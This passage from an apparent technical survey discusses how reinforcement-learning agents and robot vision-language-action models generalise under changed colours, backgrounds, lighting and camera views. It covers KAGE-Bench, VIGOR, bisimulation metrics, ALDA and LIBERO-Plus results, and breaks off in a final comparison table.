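The fairest comparison is between the two rows that share the test colours purple, lime and indigo, which neither group of agents had seen in training. Agents trained on black succeeded in 1% of episodes, while agents trained on red, green and blue succeeded in 65%.

Variety between episodes can't be the whole explanation, because agents trained on a single background image also did well with a new one. One image contains many colours and textures, and it scrolls as the character runs, so the agent sees the ground and the character against many different patches. A plain black background lacks this variety. Black also has the numerical value zero. In the two-feature calculation, a feature with the value zero would leave its weight unchanged from the start of training. Similarly, training on a black background may do little to correct the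 network's initial response to a coloured one. Cherepanov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The benefit of three images over one is less certain than it appears from the table. Success fell by only about 10% with one image and did not fall with three, and variation between seeds alone could produce a difference of that size. The version with a skeleton also favours three images, with success going from 0.97 to 0.98 with three and from 0.97 to 0.89 with one.

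### Running far without finishing

Repainting the ground from cyan to red reduced the average distance by 4%, from 452 to 434 pixels, but reduced success by 63%. Success fell more because it requires reaching a strict finishing line, and a few badly timed jumps can prevent that. An agent that gets stuck for 15 time steps can cover 485 pixels, or 97% of a perfect run, and still fail.

Under random colour shifts, the average distance rose from 407 to 421 pixels even though success fell from 0.80 to 0.07. This is probably because two of the ten agents had never learned to play and barely moved in training. The shifting colours seem to have made these two move further, which raised the average, while the eight good agents lost the precision they needed to finish.

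Return can be misleading as well. It fell from −119 to −280 in the game with repainted ground, a small drop compared with the −3,892 scored by an agent that presses buttons at random. On a scale where the random agent is at 0% and the trained agent in the original game is at 100%, the agent on red ground is still at 96%. Most of the return depends on moving steadily and not jumping needlessly, and the reward contains no bonus for finishing.

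Success is also an imperfect measure, because a policy that ignores the screen and always presses right and jump finishes 59% of episodes. After the surface change, trained agents in five of the six groups finished less often than this on average. The blind policy's return is about −5,000, because it loses ten points for jumping at every time step.

The two measures are less ambiguous when read together. The agents trained on red, green and blue finished 65% of episodes with new colours, only a little more than the blind policy, but their return of −341 shows that they weren't simply jumping all the time. Cherepanov and colleagues report success, distance and return for every pair, but they calculate their relative losses as if zero were the lowest meaningful success rate. In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues instead rescale scores so that the masked agent's result counts as zero.

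### Remedies on the hardest pairs

Cherepanov and colleagues then tried several established remedies on eight of the hardest pairs. Covering parts of the training images with randomly coloured rectangles, a form of augmentation, worked best. Agents trained this way had a success rate of 1.00 in every training setting. In the changed settings, they did better than the plain PPO agents on seven of the eight pairs.

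The improvements varied widely in size. With seven identical circles on the screen, success rose from 0.06 to 0.34, and with four added lights it rose from 0.04 to 0.23. More reliable training can't account for gains this large, since the plain agents already succeeded in at least three quarters of episodes in the training settings. On the two hardest background pairs, the return improved from −1,979 to −304 and from −1,489 to −261. With rotated hues, success rose only from 0.01 to 0.03, a gain that counts among the seven improvements but has no practical value.

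On the eighth pair, where the ground is repainted, augmentation reduced success in the changed setting from 0.32 to 0.04, possibly because the ground is itself a block of colour. An agent that has learned to ignore unfamiliar coloured blocks may also ignore the ground when it turns red. The experiments do not test this explanation, but it illustrates a general risk that augmentation will teach an agent to ignore something it later needs.

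Remedies that crop or shift the training images failed much earlier, because the agents never learned the original game. PPO with random cropping and resizing, CURL, DrQ and SVEA all had a success rate of about 0.01 in training. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that these alterations destroy information about position. To time a jump, the agent must judge how far the character is from the next step in the ground, and cropping sometimes removed the character from the picture.

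The two versions of PPO support this explanation, because they differ in the kind of augmentation and only the one with cropping failed. The other three methods are weaker evidence because they also use a different kind of learning algorithm, one that reuses old experience, and the researchers had to connect existing software to a game it wasn't written for. Either difference could have caused problems regardless of cropping.

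Stone and colleagues found the opposite in their control tasks, where random cropping was essential even without distractions and raised one method's average score from 265 to 836. A small crop probably does little harm when the agent needs to judge the posture of a simulated body, whereas the platform game depends on exact distances across the screen. KAGE-Bench contains only this game, so it can't show how many other tasks cropping would make harder.

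## Training an agent's internal model to ignore appearance

The agents in the platform game chose each action directly from the current image. Other agents learn to predict the effects of their actions and use those predictions to plan. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) aimed to make planning agents robust to unfamiliar colours, backgrounds and lighting.

### How errors grow in a world model

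A *world model* is a learned predictor of what happens next. The one in VIGOR predicts internal vectors instead of images. An encoder h turns the image xₜ at time t into a vector zₜ = h(xₜ). A dynamics model d then takes this vector and an action aₜ and predicts the next vector:

ẑₜ₊₁ = d(zₜ, aₜ)

Feeding each prediction back into d extends the forecast. TD-MPC2, the agent that Park and colleagues built on, uses these forecasts to compare many sequences of three actions. It carries out the first action of the most promising sequence, then plans again from the next image.

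Suppose an unfamiliar background shifts one component of the encoder's output by 0.2, and the dynamics model multiplies any such error by 1.5 at each step. After three steps the error has grown to 0.675, and the planner is comparing actions in a situation that doesn't exist. If the dynamics model halved the error at each step, it would shrink to 0.025 over the same three steps. A remedy can therefore reduce the encoder's initial error, make the dynamics model less sensitive to it, or both.

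### Splitting the batch

Altering the training images, known as augmentation, was already the usual way to help agents without a world model ignore appearance. DrQ shifts each training image by a few pixels. SVEA trains the agent's estimates of future reward on a mixture of original and heavily altered images, because training on heavily altered images alone makes those estimates unstable.

VIGOR uses a weak and a strong alteration. The weak one is a shift of at most four pixels. The strong one blends the shifted image with a random photograph x′ from a large collection of scenes:

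altered image = 0.5 × (shifted image) + 0.5 × x′

Training uses batches of short recorded sequences of images, actions and rewards. The software splits each batch at random into two equal halves. The first image of every sequence gets the shift, and those in one half also get the photograph. The encoder turns these first images into starting vectors, and the dynamics model predicts forward from them using the recorded actions.

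Park and colleagues then compare every prediction with the encoding of the image that the agent actually recorded at that moment, altered only by a shift. At step k, the loss is

L_dynamics = ‖d(ẑₜ₊ₖ₋₁, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁) − sg(zʷₜ₊ₖ)‖²

Here zʷ is the encoding of the shifted image. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training moves the prediction towards the target, not the reverse. The target contains no trace of the photograph, so any trace that persists in the predictions adds to the loss at every step. Each step counts half as much as the one before.

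The same encoder also supplies the vectors from which the agent estimates rewards and chooses actions, and Park and colleagues argue that the dynamics loss can distort it. They therefore add a second loss, adapted from an earlier augmentation method called SODA, which compares two encodings of the same image:

L_encoder = ‖zʷˢ/‖zʷˢ‖ − sg(zʷ/‖zʷ‖)‖²

The vector zʷˢ comes from the version with the photograph. Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, so the loss equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The loss is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles.

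Losses of this kind are called consistency losses. If a consistency loss were the only loss, the encoder could minimise it by giving every image the same vector, which would be useless. TD-MPC2's existing losses discourage this because the agent must also predict rewards from the vector, and it can't tell a good situation from a bad one if both have the same vector.

### Results on control and manipulation

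Park and colleagues trained agents in plain scenes and tested them in altered ones without further training. Six control tasks involved simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker and a pole on a cart. In four manipulation tasks, a robot arm had to open a door, lift a cube, put a nut on a peg or insert a peg into a hole. The seven distractions were a new body colour, background colour, background video, camera position, light position or light colour, and a moving light. They applied these one at a time in the control tests, at two levels of difficulty, and combined several in the manipulation tests, at three levels.

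The table gives average returns over ten random seeds. SRM, the strongest competitor, is an augmentation method that removes random bands of spatial frequencies from training images. DrQ-v2 is a later version of DrQ, and DreamerV3 is another agent with a world model.

| Method | Control, mean | Control, interquartile mean | Manipulation, mean | Manipulation, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
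| VIGOR | 777.6 | 856.9 | 131.8 | 58.7 |
| SRM | 752.0 | 834.9 | 91.8 | 50.5 |
| SVEA | 726.2 | 815.5 | 82.8 | 38.7 |
| DreamerV3 | 635.3 | 738.3 | 64.3 | 30.1 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626.1 | 739.5 | 41.0 | 15.7 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 672.2 | 40.2 | 1.7 |

VIGOR raised TD-MPC2's mean by 30% on control tasks and more than tripled it on manipulation tasks. It outperformed SRM by 3.4% on control and 43.6% on manipulation.

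An interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores. On control it is higher than the ordinary mean, because most runs went well and a minority of failures pulled the ordinary mean down. On manipulation it is less than half the ordinary mean, so a minority of high scores accounts for much of the ordinary mean, and a typical run did poorly even with VIGOR. VIGOR's lead over SRM also shrinks to 16.2%, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (50.8 to 67.2 for VIGOR, 45.5 to 55.6 for SRM).

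VIGOR's high returns came mainly from two tasks. It averaged 332.6 on inserting the peg and 143.9 on opening the door, but only 35.4 on lifting and 15.5 on the nut. The peg and door tasks account for about nine tenths of its lead over SRM. Returns also aren't comparable between tasks. Plain TD-MPC2 scored 1.0 on the door but 157.4 on the peg, so a return in the hundreds on the peg task doesn't necessarily mean that the agent inserted the peg.

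TD-MPC2's last place fits the idea that planning amplifies errors. DreamerV3 also has a world model, but it uses imagined sequences only during training and chooses its actions directly during testing. It did about as well as DrQ-v2 on control and better on manipulation. A world model is therefore not a handicap in itself, though these agents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of planning.

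VIGOR and all the other methods failed when the camera was rotated. Rotation changes the body's apparent shape and which of its parts hide others, and neither shifting an image nor overlaying a photograph imitates these effects. In some of the rotated views the body was completely out of the picture, which is more than a change in appearance.

### Removing parts of the method

Park and colleagues retrained the agent with some parts removed to find out which ones matter, using two control tasks and two manipulation tasks. The scores are higher than in the main results because they cover this smaller selection of tasks.

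| Version | Control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 822.5 | 238.3 |
| Shift only, whole batch | 690.2 | 113.4 |
| Photograph only, whole batch | 399.4 | 148.6 |
| Shift and photograph, whole batch | 516.0 | 188.6 |
| Without the dynamics loss | 734.3 | 111.1 |
| Without the encoder loss | 770.2 | 211.0 |
| Without either loss | 626.5 | 79.2 |

Blending photographs into the whole batch cut the control score to 48% of the full method's. The standard deviation was about as large as the mean, and the training curves show that these agents often failed to learn the original task, like the agents trained on cropped images in the platform game. But on manipulation tasks, blending photographs into the whole batch worked better than using shifts alone. Of the versions tested, only those with a split batch did well on both control and manipulation, and an even split did best.

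Removing the dynamics loss reduced performance by 11% on control tasks and 53% on manipulation tasks, while removing the encoder loss reduced it by 6% and 11%. Aligning the encoder's outputs alone was therefore not enough for the robot arm. This is the study's best evidence that errors in chained predictions matter.

Park and colleagues also replaced the photographs with randomly filtered images or with SRM's frequency masks. The agents still generalised well on three control tasks, and the researchers call the method's robustness "augmentation-agnostic". Their detailed results don't fully support this, because the choice of alteration still affects which changes an agent can withstand. Agents trained with random filters coped with new colours but did much worse with background videos, which look more like photographs than like filtered images.

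The method also works outside TD-MPC2. Adding it to DreamerV3 raised the mean score from 635.3 to 767.8 on control tasks and from 64.3 to 98.1 on manipulation tasks. The gain on manipulation was uneven. The score for opening the door rose from 35.0 to 175.2, but the score for lifting fell from 23.7 to 12.6.

### Equal rewards and equal futures

Augmentation requires a designer to choose the alterations. Bisimulation, the notion of equivalence from the first section, instead derives what matters from rewards and their consequences. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use a version that measures how far two states are from being equivalent. This *bisimulation metric* is

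d(i, j) = maxₐ [(1 − c) |Rᵢ(a) − Rⱼ(a)| + c W(Pᵢ(a), Pⱼ(a))]

Rᵢ(a) is the reward for action a in state i, Pᵢ(a) gives the probabilities of the next states, and c, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much the future counts. W is the Wasserstein distance between two sets of probabilities. To calculate it, multiply each amount of probability moved between two states by the distance d between them, and add up the results. W is the smallest total that turns one set into the other. The definition is recursive because the distance between two states depends on the distances between their successors.

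In this example, c = 0.5 and a robot can only go forward. Corridor A leads to a room with a charger, where the next step earns one point. Corridor B leads to an empty room, where the next step earns nothing. Corridor C leads to the room with the charger 80% of the time and to the empty room otherwise. The episode ends after either room.

| Pair | Difference in reward | Distance between futures (W) | d |
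|---|---|---|---|
| Charger room and empty room | 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| A and A repainted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repainting corridor A may change every pixel but does not affect the metric, whereas a small sign does, even if it is all that distinguishes A from B.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues train an encoder so that the distance between two encoded images matches their bisimulation distance. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), estimates this distance from recorded rewards and a learned dynamics model. It uses the actions the agent takes instead of taking the maximum over all actions, which is hard to compute from images. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes the maximum as excessively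 pessimistic, because one action with different results is enough to make two states count as far apart, even if no sensible agent would take it.

DBC has performed poorly in later comparisons. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained agents on six control tasks with changing colours, camera positions and background videos, then tested them with new videos. DBC's average score was 68, compared with 277 for DreamerV3 and 599 for HRSSM, which adds bisimulation to a world model like DreamerV3's.

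Freed and colleagues' own method, VIBES, averaged 701 without computing any distances. It trains the internal vector to predict the reward and the next internal vector. A second network also predicts the next internal vector, but from the full history of images and actions. Training penalises the encoder whenever this second network predicts better, since the vector must then lack something useful. The pressure to remove distractions comes from a fixed amount of noise, which limits how much information the vector can carry, and not from these losses.

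Matching distances probably doesn't help much by itself. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared five methods of this type across 370 task configurations. Training the encoder on the distance loss alone did little to help it filter out noise. SimSR, one of the most successful methods, owed much of its performance on non-image tasks to predicting its own next vector and rescaling its features.

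Bisimulation also seems to need distractions during training. In Park and colleagues' tests, where agents trained in plain scenes, HRSSM scored only slightly above DreamerV3 on control (663.1 against 635.3) and below it on manipulation (45.1 against 64.3). This is probably because a plain background never varies, so the training data contain no pairs of images with the same future but different backgrounds from which the encoder could learn to represent such images alike.

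### Keeping colour and position apart

A *disentangled* representation gives each source of variation its own component, for example one number for colour and another for position. The agent can keep both and base its actions on position alone. ALDA, a method developed by Batra and Sukhatme, combines a disentangled representation with a memory of familiar values. They described it in *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* (2024) and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

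ALDA's encoder reduces an image to 12 numbers, and a decoder must reconstruct the image from them. Each number has its own list of 12 stored values. If the encoder produces the number f and the stored values are v₁ to v₁₂, the agent uses a weighted average of the stored values:

z = Σₖ wₖvₖ, with wₖ proportional to exp(−β|f − vₖ|)

The stored values start out evenly spaced between −1 and 1. With β = 100, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest value. If an unfamiliar colour pushes one of the encoder's numbers to 1.7, the memory returns it to 1, and the other 11 numbers do not change.

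On four control tasks, ALDA did better in the changed settings than every other method tested except SVEA, which it matched in some cases. SVEA had trained with overlaid photographs, and Batra and Sukhatme point out that such images probably resemble the test scenes. ALDA had trained only on the original scenes. All the methods did much worse when the camera shook and a video played in the background.

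The memory appears to help with generalisation. On a walking task, an agent with a disentangling encoder but no memory started well in the changed settings, then declined as training continued. To Batra and Sukhatme's surprise, lowering β from 100 to 1 made little difference to generalisation, even though the memory then blends its stored values instead of picking one. This may be because, in the formula, increasing f beyond the largest stored value doesn't change the weights, whatever β is. The memory therefore limits the effect of an extreme f even when it blends stored values.

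It is less clear that the encoder separates colour from everything else. Batra and Sukhatme found separate components for colour when they trained ALDA on scenes with changing colours. But the main test used agents trained with fixed colours, so their training did not favour a separate component for colour. Different sets of independent factors can also explain the same images equally well. If x and y are independent, normally distributed factors with equal variance, so are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. If x is colour and y is position, each of the new factors mixes the two, and we cannot tell from the data that the first pair is the right one.

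Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, tested the value of disentanglement on a much larger scale. They trained 240 encoders on simulated images of a three-jointed robot finger and a cube in eight colours. They froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies to reach or push the cube, using only four of the colours. They tested the policies on the other four colours, on colours that neither the encoders nor the policies had seen, on a sphere in place of the cube, and on a real robot.

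Disentanglement did not predict which policies would generalise. It correlated weakly with generalisation to colours in the encoder's training data, but the correlation vanished when the researchers compared encoders whose output was equally informative about the scene. There was no correlation for colours new to the encoder. These policies had no memory like ALDA's, so the result doesn't contradict Batra and Sukhatme, but it suggests that separating the factors is not enough for a policy to generalise.

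Adding noise to the images while training the encoder also improved generalisation to new colours and to the real robot. To predict success, the researchers used a test that took little compute. They trained a small network to estimate facts such as the cube's position from the encoder's output, then measured its errors on images with a similar kind of change. They used this test to select 50 reaching policies for a trial with green and blue cubes on the real robot, and about 80% of them brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube.

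### When the ignored detail matters

Training data alone can't establish that a detail is irrelevant. A background that never changed during training may be decoration, or it may matter later. Each approach therefore adds an assumption about what is irrelevant, and a wrong assumption can remove information the agent needs.

Augmentation assumes that the chosen alterations don't change anything the task depends on. Suppose a designer randomly recolours images from the T-junction to make the robot ignore the colour of the wall, and some of the alterations turn the red lamp green. The encoder loss then requires the recoloured image to have the same vector as the original. Because the recoloured image looks just like a genuine image of a green lamp, both lamps must have the same vector. If the encoder satisfies the loss perfectly, the robot can only guess, with an expected score of 50%.

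Bisimulation relies on the rewards in training to reveal everything that matters. If the robot in the corridors has never reached the charger, every recorded reward is zero, and a distance of zero between all states satisfies the definition of the metric. An encoder trained to match that distance would discard even the sign that points to the charger. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) describes such rare or constant rewards as common in real tasks.

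A new goal causes a similar problem. Batra and Sukhatme give the example of a robot arm that first stacks a blue cube and then a red one. Information about the red cube may be irrelevant to the first task but essential to the second. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES must relearn its representation whenever the reward changes.

Some methods focus on the parts of a scene that the agent's actions affect. Freed and colleagues suspect this is why earlier methods did poorly on a task where an arm must reach a randomly placed target. The arm's movements don't affect the target, but the reward depends on it. HRSSM scored 598 on this task and VIBES scored 930.

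ALDA keeps details that the current task doesn't need, so that a later task can use them. However, its memory treats an unfamiliar value as a distorted version of a familiar one. This helps when the background is a strange colour. But if a cube is further to the left than any cube in training, the memory may replace its position with one at the edge of the familiar range, and the arm will reach for the wrong place.

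A relabelling would undermine the same assumption. If a triangle replaces the red lamp at the junction, the robot can learn which way to turn only from the triangle. An encoder that maps unfamiliar shapes to familiar ones, or filters them out as distractions, removes that cue.

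## Robot arms under new lighting, backgrounds and camera positions

Each simulated arm in the VIGOR tests learned a single task from rewards. Many robotics groups instead train one network on dozens of tasks and tell it in words which one to do. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm.

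OpenVLA is one of ten such models that Fei, Wang and colleagues tested in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025). Its image encoder turns a camera picture into a series of vectors, one for each small patch. A language model with seven billion parameters reads these vectors and the instruction, then predicts a movement the way it would predict the next word. A movement consists of seven numbers: three for the gripper's displacement, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. Each number can take 256 values, and each value has an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model learns by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from rewards. It trains first on about 970,000 demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then on a smaller set for the tasks at hand. Some later models, such as OpenVLA-OFT and π0, output continuous numbers instead of vocabulary entries. Many also receive readings of the arm's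 own position and a second picture from a camera on its wrist.

A common test is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite the arm must find a black bowl from a description of its location, and in the Object suite it puts groceries in a basket. The Goal suite includes opening a drawer and turning on a stove, and the Long suite has longer tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. Models now complete almost all of these tasks. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports success in 98.35% of 2,000 episodes. But the demonstrations and the test use the same camera position, lighting and wording, so you can't tell from these scores whether a model depends on them.

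### Seven kinds of change

LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 altered versions of the 40 tasks, divided into seven groups. In the notation of the first section, five groups change the observation function φ, and the other two change p, the probability of starting in each state.

| Kind of change | What differs | Variants | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position or angle of the main camera | 1,599 | φ |
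| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 1,142 | φ |
| Background | Textures of the room and the work surface | 1,076 | φ |
| Sensor noise | Blur, fog, distortion as if through textured glass | 1,601 | φ |
| Rewording | The same instruction in other words | 1,537 | φ |
| Robot pose | Starting angles of the arm's joints | 1,550 | p |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a new position for the target | 1,525 | p |

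The instruction is part of what the agent perceives, so rewording it is a surface change as long as the meaning stays the same. Sometimes it doesn't. One variant of "push the plate to the front of the stove" no longer mentions the front, and instead asks the agent to "propel the flat surface used for holding food" towards the area for adjusting cooking heat.

A new robot pose or layout doesn't change the rules, but the arm may have to follow a path that differs from every demonstration. These two groups make up 31% of the variants, and including them in an average can reverse a comparison. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports a total of 72.7% for its model, against 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. Weighting the published rates by the number of variants gives PLaW-VLA 69% and OpenVLA-OFT 77% on the five surface changes. PLaW-VLA leads overall because it scores 82% on the pose and layout changes, compared with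 53% for OpenVLA-OFT.

### What the first models lost

Fei and colleagues began with 14,000 candidate variants and later removed those that all or most of their models had solved. The table gives each model's success rate on the original tasks, then the percentage points it lost under each kind of change, measured before this filtering.

| Model | Original | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Rewording | Robot pose | Layout |
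|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 75.4 | 72.1 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 49.7 | 72.4 | 44.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.4 | 11.3 | 4.7 | 20.4 | 15.6 | 59.9 | 20.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 78.5 | 27.1 | 2.8 | 43.9 | 22.1 | 51.6 | 23.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6 | 39.7 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 21.3 | 14.0 | 67.0 | 24.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 78.4 | 14.6 | 15.7 | 14.8 | 33.2 | 87.6 | 23.8 |
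| π0-fast | 85.5 | 19.1 | 12.5 | 17.8 | 9.7 | 22.2 | 60.7 | 15.2 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 83.9 | 56.9 | 37.4 | 70.3 | 20.9 | 46.8 | 24.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 78.8 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 34.9 | 48.9 | 39.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 90.9 | 36.1 | 15.2 | 69.9 | 23.4 | 44.9 | 60.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 39.2 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 23.7 | 17.4 | 60.8 | 21.0 |

On average, moving the camera lowered scores by 62 points and changing the arm's starting pose lowered them by 60, compared with 30 for lighting and 23 for backgrounds. The drops varied widely between models. With new lighting, OpenVLA's score fell by 72 points, while five of the other models fell by no more than 15.

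The wrist camera accounts for part of this. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT's loss under camera changes rose from 37 to 79 points, and its loss under new lighting rose from 11 to 27. LIBERO-Plus moves only the main camera, as *ViewDreamer* (2026) points out, so a model with a wrist camera still receives one familiar view. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's picture with a black frame, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. A model may therefore score well under camera changes because it can use the view from the new position, or because it can manage without the main camera. To rule out reliance on the wrist camera, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) hides the wrist view in training and testing, so its scores can't be compared with the usual ones.

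Rewording the instruction lowered scores by only 25 points on average, but Fei and colleagues suspected that the models were not using it. When they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT's score on the Object suite hardly changed, and only its score on the Long suite fell substantially. They then changed the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup when both were in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the models usually still picked up the original object.

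The last test exposes a shortcut, although it changes the reward and so is not a surface change. In the demonstrations, the look of a scene often shows which object to pick up, and a model that relies on this makes little use of the instruction. Such a model will still perform well when the instruction is reworded, even though it doesn't understand the new wording. The models had also learned where the target usually stands. Several of them performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target had moved.

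### Higher scores in 2026

OpenVLA-OFT had the best total of the original ten models, at 69.6%. Several models have since passed it without training on LIBERO-Plus variants. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% on all 10,030 variants for a model called ABot-M0, and *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5, the successor to π0.

In *DIVA*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT to weaken image patches that have little to do with the instruction, which raised the total by three points. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their JAM models to predict an encoding of a future camera image as well as the next movements. When the models started from a vision-language model, this extra prediction raised the total from 77.0% to 81.1%.

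The table splits the totals into surface changes and changes to the starting state, again weighting each rate by the number of variants.

| Model | Total | Five surface changes | Robot pose and layout | Camera alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 | 77 | 53 | 56.4 |
| DIVA | 72.6 | 80 | 55 | 62.4 |
| JAM, vision-language version | 81.1 | 84 | 73 | 80.8 |
| π0.5 | 84.6 | 86 | 81 | 72.0 |
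| OpenVLA-OFT after training on varied scenes | 79.5 | 91 | 54 | 92.8 |

The rows differ in more than the models. π0.5 had extensive earlier training on robot data, while JAM had none. Yu and colleagues tested JAM on a fixed sample of 1,506 variants instead of the full set. The last row comes from Fei and colleagues, who gave OpenVLA-OFT over 20,000 additional demonstrations in altered scenes, a form of augmentation. The camera angles in these demonstrations differed from the test angles by 5°, so the 92.8% score shows only that the model can handle viewpoints close to those in its training data. The extra data contained no new arm poses or moved targets, and the model's score on those two groups hardly improved.

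For this reason, the LIBERO-Plus leaderboard separately lists models trained on its data. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) was not trained on that data. It scored 69.2% overall, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT, but 77.2% under camera changes. It also solved 53.3% of the variants at the highest of five difficulty levels, where Fei and colleagues had placed variants that none of four earlier models could solve.

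Scores under camera changes have improved unevenly. *ViewDreamer* raised its camera score from 40.7% to 53.6%, mostly by building on a model that had learned from several viewpoints. In one version of JAM, predicting an encoding of the future instead of generating a future image raised the camera score from 57.9% to 83.8%. In another version, which started from a video generator, a similar change raised it only from 24.2% to 25.4%.

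### Why a new viewpoint is harder than a new light

In a simple model of a camera, a point in the scene appears in the image at

u = fX/Z, v = fY/Z

Here Z is the point's distance along the camera's line of sight, X and Y are its distances to the side of that line and above it, and f is the focal length. A new lamp changes the brightness and colour at position (u, v), but not the position. A new camera position changes X, Y and Z, which moves almost everything in the image.

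Suppose a camera looks straight down at a table, with the gripper directly below it and a bowl 20 cm to the gripper's right. The robot has learned to move in the direction in which the bowl appears from the centre of the image, by a distance proportional to how far from the centre it appears. This rule still works if the room gets darker. But if someone turns the camera by 30° about its line of sight, the bowl's direction in the image also changes by 30°, and the gripper heads 30° off course. It travels the correct 20 cm but ends up 2 × 20 × sin 15° ≈ 10 cm from the bowl. With a turn of 75°, it ends up 24 cm away, farther from the bowl than when it started. Moving a tilted camera around the table rotates directions in a similar way.

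When a camera turns on the spot, how far each point moves in the image doesn't depend on its distance from the camera, but when the camera shifts sideways, near objects move further than distant ones. A sideways shift of 5 cm moves an object half a metre away twice as far across the image as an object one metre away, so no single correction to the image restores the old view. Some objects may also disappear behind others.

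When the camera moves, the bowl still looks like a bowl, as in a nuisance change, but its place in the image now corresponds to a different physical location, as in a relabelling. The image often contains enough information to work out the new correspondence because the arm is visible. A model with access to its gripper's actual position can compare that with where the gripper appears in the image. Training with a single fixed camera does not require the model to learn this comparison.

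In *ViewPACT*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate the positions and orientations of the gripper and relevant objects relative to the camera, as well as to choose movements. In simulation, the success rate from unseen camera positions rose from 37.4% to 78.4%. On four tasks with a real robot, the full method succeeded in 68.1% of trials, compared with 30.6% for the best alternative.

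### Separate signals for "where" and "what"

In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) address a different problem, which is how to apply a skill learned with one object to another. They trained models to rotate a carrot and move a banana backwards, then asked them to rotate the banana. Existing models found the banana but moved it backwards. The researchers therefore designed their own model, w²VLA, to receive the object ("where") and the skill ("what") as separate signals.

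A frozen network that relates images to text first compares the object's name with every patch of the image. The comparison produces a heatmap, which is brightest where the object is. A small trainable network turns the heatmap into two vectors, γ and β, which adjust the internal vector h that represents the state of the robot:

h′ = γ ⊙ h + β

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the vectors component by component. The model then makes a second adjustment of the same kind, using the name of the skill. Training hides the model's general view of the image half the time, so that it learns to rely on these two signals. On a real robot, w²VLA scored 91.7% of the available points on new pairings of skills and objects, against 38.2% for π0.5.

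On LIBERO-Plus, new backgrounds reduced w²VLA's success rate only from 88.6% to 87.5%, but new camera positions reduced it to 9.8%. The test set-up partly explains why most surface changes had little effect. The frozen network couldn't detect some of LIBERO's objects, such as a "cream cheese" that is just a blue box, so Tsagkas and colleagues took the objects' exact outlines from the simulator. Blur and shadows don't affect those outlines. Rewording the commands didn't reduce success because a separate planner translated each new wording into the original command before passing it to the model.

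These outlines show that the model could still accurately identify which patches contained the object from the new camera viewpoint. It failed to link those patches to the right arm movements, as in the example of the turned camera. OTTER, a model that also uses a frozen encoder but doesn't separate the signals in this way, succeeded in 49.1% of its episodes under camera changes. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest converting the heatmap into three-dimensional positions relative to the robot's base, but have not tested this.

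### Movements in a local frame

*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's output instead. Most models express movements in fixed coordinates, so pulling one drawer 10 cm east is (10, 0, 0) and pulling another drawer 10 cm north is (0, 10, 0), although the actions are alike. If the first axis always points out of the drawer, both actions become (10, 0, 0).

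Their method, MCF-Proto, predicts a suitable set of axes from the current observation. These axes form a rotation Rₜ, which converts a movement in the local frame into fixed coordinates:

Δx = Rₜ Δx_local

For the northern drawer, Rₜ is a quarter turn. The model builds Δx_local by mixing a small set of basic movements that all tasks share. Training compares only the final movement Δx with the demonstration, so nobody has to label the correct axes. Training also penalises abrupt rotations of the axes between time steps.

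The table compares success rates for both remedies. OTTER and OpenVLA-OFT serve as reference points.

| Model | Original | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Rewording | Robot pose | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 9.8 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| OTTER | 77.2 | 49.1 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 60.4 | 20.6 | 47.6 | 52.3 |
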